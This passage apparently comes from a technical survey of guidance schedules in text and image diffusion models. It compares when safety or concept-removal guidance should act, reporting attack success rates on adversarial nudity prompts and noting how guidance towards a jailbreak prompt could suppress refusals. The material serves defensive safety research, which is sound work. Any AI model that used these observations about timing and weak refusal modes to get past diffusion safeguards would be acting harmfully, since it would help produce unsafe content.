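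Rojas and colleagues derive a formula for guidance whose strength changes during the run. In a version with two periods, early and late, which take up shares a and b of the run, the final distribution is

a² × (both words under early guidance) + b² × (both words under late guidance) + 2ab × (first word revealed under early guidance, second under late)

If the two periods are equally long, both words appear in the early period in a quarter of the runs, both appear in the late period in another quarter, and one appears in each period in the remaining half. The full formula has three periods and six terms of the same kind.

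Rojas and colleagues plotted the mixed term for an artificial dataset with overlapping clusters. They found that it looked most like the result of the later guidance, and concluded that a good schedule is weak at first and stronger in the middle and at the end. The formula itself does not favour late guidance, though. Take an outcome with a probability of 60%, which guidance would raise to 90% if it stayed on throughout, as with "basil" above. The effect of guidance in only one half of the run depends on how the two words determine the outcome:

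| What determines the outcome | Guidance in the first half only | Guidance in the second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Either word, because each implies the other | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| One particular word, independent of the other | 75% | 75% |
| Whether the two words match | 67.5% | 82.5% |

In the top row, the first word the sampler reveals determines the rest, and three quarters of runs reveal it in the first half. A stock refusal works this way because one word of it implies the others. In the bottom row, the first word carries no information on its own, so only guidance on the second word helps. An instruction that is harmful only because of one combination of ingredients would be closer to this case. The same formula can therefore support either early or late guidance.

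### Tests of schedules in masked diffusion

Rojas and colleagues then compared schedules on a masked model that generates ImageNet pictures. They measured quality by FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A lower FID is better, and both poor quality and missing variety raise it. Schedules that increased guidance improved the results, with a gradual rise working better than a sudden switch, while decreasing guidance consistently made the pictures worse.

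This is direct evidence that strong early guidance can harm a masked model, but only for pictures. Their experiment with LLaDA varied the strength and the correction for speed, and did not compare schedules. The nearest evidence for text comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that switching guidance off at the commitment horizon made LLaDA's responses more fluent in 11 of 12 subtasks. In that setting, the benefit came from early guidance, and late guidance reduced fluency. The two findings can both be right, because FID also depends on variety across thousands of pictures, while fluency is a property of single responses.

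### Three stages in continuous diffusion

In *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) give a more detailed account of how guidance reduces variety in image models with Gaussian noise. They analyse prompts that several kinds of picture would satisfy, representing each kind as a cluster, or mode. They divide a run into three stages.

At the start, noise hides the separate modes, and denoising moves every sample towards their weighted average. Guidance of strength w moves it towards w times that average. Suppose 30% of the pictures belong to a mode at −1 and 70% to a mode at +1. The average is 0.4, so guidance with w = 5 pulls samples towards 2, which is beyond the more common mode.

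In the middle stage, the modes separate and each sample moves towards the mode whose region it is in. The weaker mode still has a region under guidance, but few samples are left there by this time. In the last stage, guidance draws the samples in each mode closer to the mode's centre, which removes small differences between them.

Jin and colleagues tested for both kinds of loss in modern image models. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong early guidance produced mostly rooms with large windows and cool colours, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts. To study late guidance, they started from identical noise, made small random changes partway through, and compared the finished pictures of a futuristic city. With strong late guidance, the flying cars were nearly the same in every picture, and the average squared difference between pictures was 0.0025, compared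 with 0.0103 when guidance stayed weak. Each test used one prompt, so they illustrate the theory more than they measure the size of the effect.

The theory suggests weak guidance at both ends of the run and strong guidance in the middle. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already obtained better images in 2024 with a similar schedule, which applied guidance only during a limited interval. Jin and colleagues compared that schedule with constant guidance and with their own, which rises to a peak and then falls. ImageReward is a score for overall quality, and higher is better. Every run used ten network evaluations.

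| Schedule | FID, w = 3 | FID, w = 9 | ImageReward, w = 3 | ImageReward, w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 28.3 | 39.0 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Limited interval | 30.5 | 28.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Rising, then falling | 27.9 | 30.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

At w = 9, both schedules were far better than constant guidance. At w = 3, the limited interval was worse, presumably because it applied too little guidance in total. A schedule seems to help mainly by avoiding the damage from overly strong guidance.

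### Image safety methods that wait

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), one of the first safety methods for image diffusion, deliberately applies no safety guidance in the earliest steps. It adds a third prediction to classifier-free guidance, based on a written list of unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and cruelty. The sampler moves towards the user's prompt, and moves away from the listed subjects only in those parts of the internal representation where the prompt would lead towards them.

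A warm-up setting delays the safety guidance. Schramowski and colleagues wanted to remove unsuitable details while keeping the picture's composition, which strong guidance at the start could replace entirely. They recommend a delay of 5 to 20 steps in a run of about 50, and never more than half the run.

The experiments tested four settings of increasing strength on Stable Diffusion, generating ten images for each of 4,703 prompts. Two automatic classifiers judged whether an image was inappropriate.

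| Setting | Warm-up steps | Guidance scale | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 9% | 18.8 |

Safety improves as guidance starts earlier, but we can't tell from the table whether the timing is responsible, because the guidance scale also rises 25-fold from the weak to the maximum setting. The threshold that selects which parts to change rises too, and all but the weak setting use momentum, which builds up during the warm-up and strengthens the guidance afterwards. The classifiers' false alarms may account for most of the 9% that remains at the maximum setting. Schramowski and colleagues suggest such strong guidance for sensitive uses, such as software for children, where preserving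 the original picture matters less.

*Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the start time. It reports the best overall results when safety guidance began at step 15 of 50. Starting earlier changed the image's meaning considerably, while starting later had little effect because the main details had already formed. The best starting step also varied between prompts. Starting 30% of the way through is late compared with the Safety-Aware Denoiser, whose window in the jailbreak tests had nearly closed by then.

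### Image safety methods that start at once

The original safe denoiser, from which Yusuf and colleagues derived their method, acts only in the first 22% of the run. In *Safety-Guided Flow* (2026), Kim, Kim and Park describe this window as a heuristic based on the idea that early steps set the coarse structure. They compare it with sparse repellency, which Kirchhof and colleagues introduced in *Shielded Diffusion* (2025).

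Sparse repellency checks at every step whether to apply guidance, so it has no fixed window. The sampler predicts the finished picture and measures its distance d from every picture in a protected set. It pushes the prediction directly away from a protected picture only if d is smaller than a chosen radius r, with a force proportional to r − d. In practice, most of the pushing happens early and stops before the end of the run, because a prediction that has moved beyond r needs no further push unless it returns.

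*Safety-Guided Flow* treats both methods as versions of one rule. The rule measures how far the predicted picture is from a collection of unsafe pictures, giving more weight to the closest ones, and moves the prediction in the direction that increases this distance fastest. The paper also tries to prove that such guidance should come early.

The proof tracks a sample's distance from the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures. It assumes that, near the boundary, the model's own denoising changes this distance at a rate of at most L times the distance. If denoising carries samples away from the boundary at that rate, the effect of a push grows over time, so a fixed amount of guidance achieves more when the sampler uses it earlier. With L = 3 and a deadline 40% of the way through the run, a push at the start has e^(3 × 0.4) = 3.3 times the effect of an equal push at the deadline.

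But the stated assumption also allows denoising to carry safe samples back towards the boundary. In that case, an early push would shrink to 30% of its original size by the deadline, and later guidance would be better. The argument therefore establishes that early guidance is more efficient under a certain condition, not in general.

In Raya and Ambrogioni's theory, denoising erases differences before the transition and enlarges them afterwards, so a single run may include both situations. If safe and unsafe pictures separate in this way, guidance is most efficient near the transition, not at the first step. That would fit the image methods that delay guidance, although nobody has located the transition for their prompts.

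The experiments in *Safety-Guided Flow* are stronger evidence than the proof. Kim, Kim and Park gave Stable Diffusion adversarial prompts for nude images and used a detector to judge the results. They first lengthened the guidance window at constant strength, then lengthened it while keeping the total guidance constant, and finally moved a short window from the start of the run towards the end. On all three sets of prompts, the attack success rate was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of the run.

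Applying guidance in a short window, and moving that window across the denoising steps at a constant strength setting, is close to a fair test of whether intervention works best early. Every pixel can change until the end, so the test also avoids a problem with masked text, where early guidance has more open positions to act on. However, the guidance still depends on how close the prediction is to the unsafe images, so the same setting can push harder at one step than at another.

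Surprisingly, ASR rose when guidance continued at the same strength after the early steps. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, guidance over the whole run left some samples near the unsafe region and distorted neighbouring safe ones.

Two other tests compare early guidance with guidance throughout denoising. In the first, the model had learned to copy its training images, and guidance pushed it away from them. Copying is measured as the 95th percentile of the outputs' similarity to training images. In the second, guidance pushed Stable Diffusion 3 away from training images to make its pictures of each class more varied. The Vendi score measures this variety, and a higher score means more variety.

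| Test and measure | No guidance | Whole run | Early steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (lower is better) | 0.437 | 0.317 | 0.328 |
| FID in the copying test | 41.2 | 43.1 | 32.4 |
| Variety, Vendi score | 2.88 | 3.14 | 3.08 |
| FID in the variety test | 29.8 | 37.3 | 32.0 |

Guidance applied only in the early steps achieved 91% of the reduction in copying and more than three quarters of the gain in variety that guidance at every step achieved, and it produced better images.

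### Guidance that follows the prompt or the picture

Any fixed schedule has to compromise between prompts. *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes how negative guidance with a constant weight causes visual artifacts or drift from the prompt when the weight is too high, and fails under attack when it is too low.

*SafeGuide* (2026) adjusts both the timing and the strength of guidance. It finds that unsafe content emerges in different phases of generation for different prompts, so a window that suits one prompt can be too early or too late for another. It therefore uses a bell-shaped schedule, in which guidance rises to a peak and then falls. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the timing and strength from the prompt and the phase of generation. The paper reports that this outperforms existing methods that guide the model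 during sampling, which suggests that guidance should not always be strongest at the first step.

Another approach is to decide when to intervene based on the predicted picture rather than the step number. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) predict the finished picture at each step and use a classifier to rate its safety. If the rating falls on the unsafe side of a threshold, the sampler adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt at that step in the direction that would make the predicted picture safer.

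On adversarial prompts for nudity, one version of this method produced safe pictures 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 8% for the unmodified model. Its pictures were also closer to the original model's output than Safe Latent Diffusion's, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.65, and it took about the same time. The two methods use different kinds of guidance, so the threshold may explain only part of the improvement. At the earliest steps, the predicted picture is a blurred average of many possible ones, which gives the classifier little information.

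### Guided edits that later steps undo

Guidance can succeed at one step and lose its effect at the next. Kim and Do (2025), in *Don't Let It Fade*, call this update-forgetting. In one of their examples, guidance towards positive sentiment changed a word to "clean", and a later denoising step changed it to "dirty".

The main tests used simplex diffusion, which gives each position a list of scores for the whole vocabulary and adds Gaussian noise to those scores. Every word can change until the end of the run. At each step, a separate classifier estimates how well the text fits the goal, and the sampler moves the scores in the direction that would improve this estimate. The next denoising step then updates all the words, whether or not guidance has just changed them.

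Kim and Do measured the loss with a classifier for film reviews. At each step they identified the five words that mattered most to the classifier and compared its confidence before and after the next denoising step. Confidence fell by 3% to 4% on average, but often by more than 10% when most of those words changed. Runs whose words changed more from step to step also produced less fluent text. This is only a correlation, and a run that is going badly may change more as a result.

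Their remedy, token timestep allocation, gives each word its own noise level. A word with a low level changes little at the next step, and a word with a high level remains open to revision. The adaptive version uses

tᵢ = αt + (1 − α)(1 − gᵢ)t

where t is the noise level for the whole text and gᵢ is the word's importance to the classifier, scaled from 0 to 1. With t = 100 and α = 0.6, the most important word gets a level of 60, a word of middling importance gets 80, and the least important gets 100. A simpler version ignores importance and gives the lowest levels to words near the beginning of the text.

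| Method | Steps | Average toxicity | Perplexity, toxicity test | Correct sentiment | Perplexity, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESS, an earlier simplex model | 1,000 | 14.6 | 58.8 | 71.1% | 31.7 |
| Token timestep allocation | 200 | 12.2 | 40.6 | 94.7% | 20.5 |
| Token timestep allocation | 50 | 12.5 | 59.5 | 88.7% | 47.3 |

With a fifth of the steps, the new method controlled sentiment much better and reduced toxicity somewhat. Kim and Do had also retrained their model to work with fewer steps, so the table does not isolate the effect of the noise levels. The toxicity experiments used the simpler version, which protects words by position rather than by relevance to toxicity.

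In a plain masked model, later steps cannot undo a committed token, so early guidance is more durable than in simplex diffusion. This gives developers good reason to expect that they can switch guidance off sooner. However, the protection covers only committed tokens. In a 128-token response with two commitments per step, the sampler keeps only two of the predictions that guidance changes at the first step. If guidance stops after a quarter of the run, it can influence the rest of the response only through the roughly 32 tokens already committed.

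Samplers that can revise their tokens lose some of this protection. In DiffusionGemma, for example, a refusal word from an early guided step might disappear after guidance ends. A developer could leave guidance on longer, or use Kim and Do's method of protecting the important words. Protecting words can also preserve a bad early choice.

### Why early guidance can help safety and harm variety

Early guidance has a strong effect in both lines of research. Jin and colleagues object to it because it removes a whole kind of image, but a safety researcher trying to eliminate a kind of output wants that effect.

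The effect of guidance depends on its direction. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and only the last is unsafe. Applying the safe-denoiser identity exactly would remove the unsafe answers and leave the others in their original proportions, at about 53%, 32% and 16%. If the developer instead used classifier-free guidance with w = 2, and the model would give all four with equal probability without the prompt, the probabilities would be about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%. The most common answer becomes more common, the other safe answers become rarer, and a few unsafe answers remain.

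If a jailbreak prompt leads to harmful answers more often than to refusals, refusal is the weaker mode, and strong early guidance towards the prompt could suppress it. Good results for early safety guidance therefore don't justify strengthening every kind of guidance in the early denoising steps.

Guidance away from a set of examples does not necessarily reduce variety. In a test by Kim, Kim and Park, it raised the Vendi score, which measures variety. But stronger guidance can raise the score by distorting the images. When they applied sparse repellency at high strength in the early steps, the Vendi score rose from 2.9 to 5.9, and FID worsened from 29.8 to 48.5.

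Practical safety guidance removes unsafe content imprecisely and distorts some of the other output. For example, the first corrections of the Safety-Aware Denoiser can also suppress ordinary words that are common in its negation set. This matters little when a request is clearly harmful, because refusals don't need to be varied, but for a harmless request it can remove good answers without preventing any harm.
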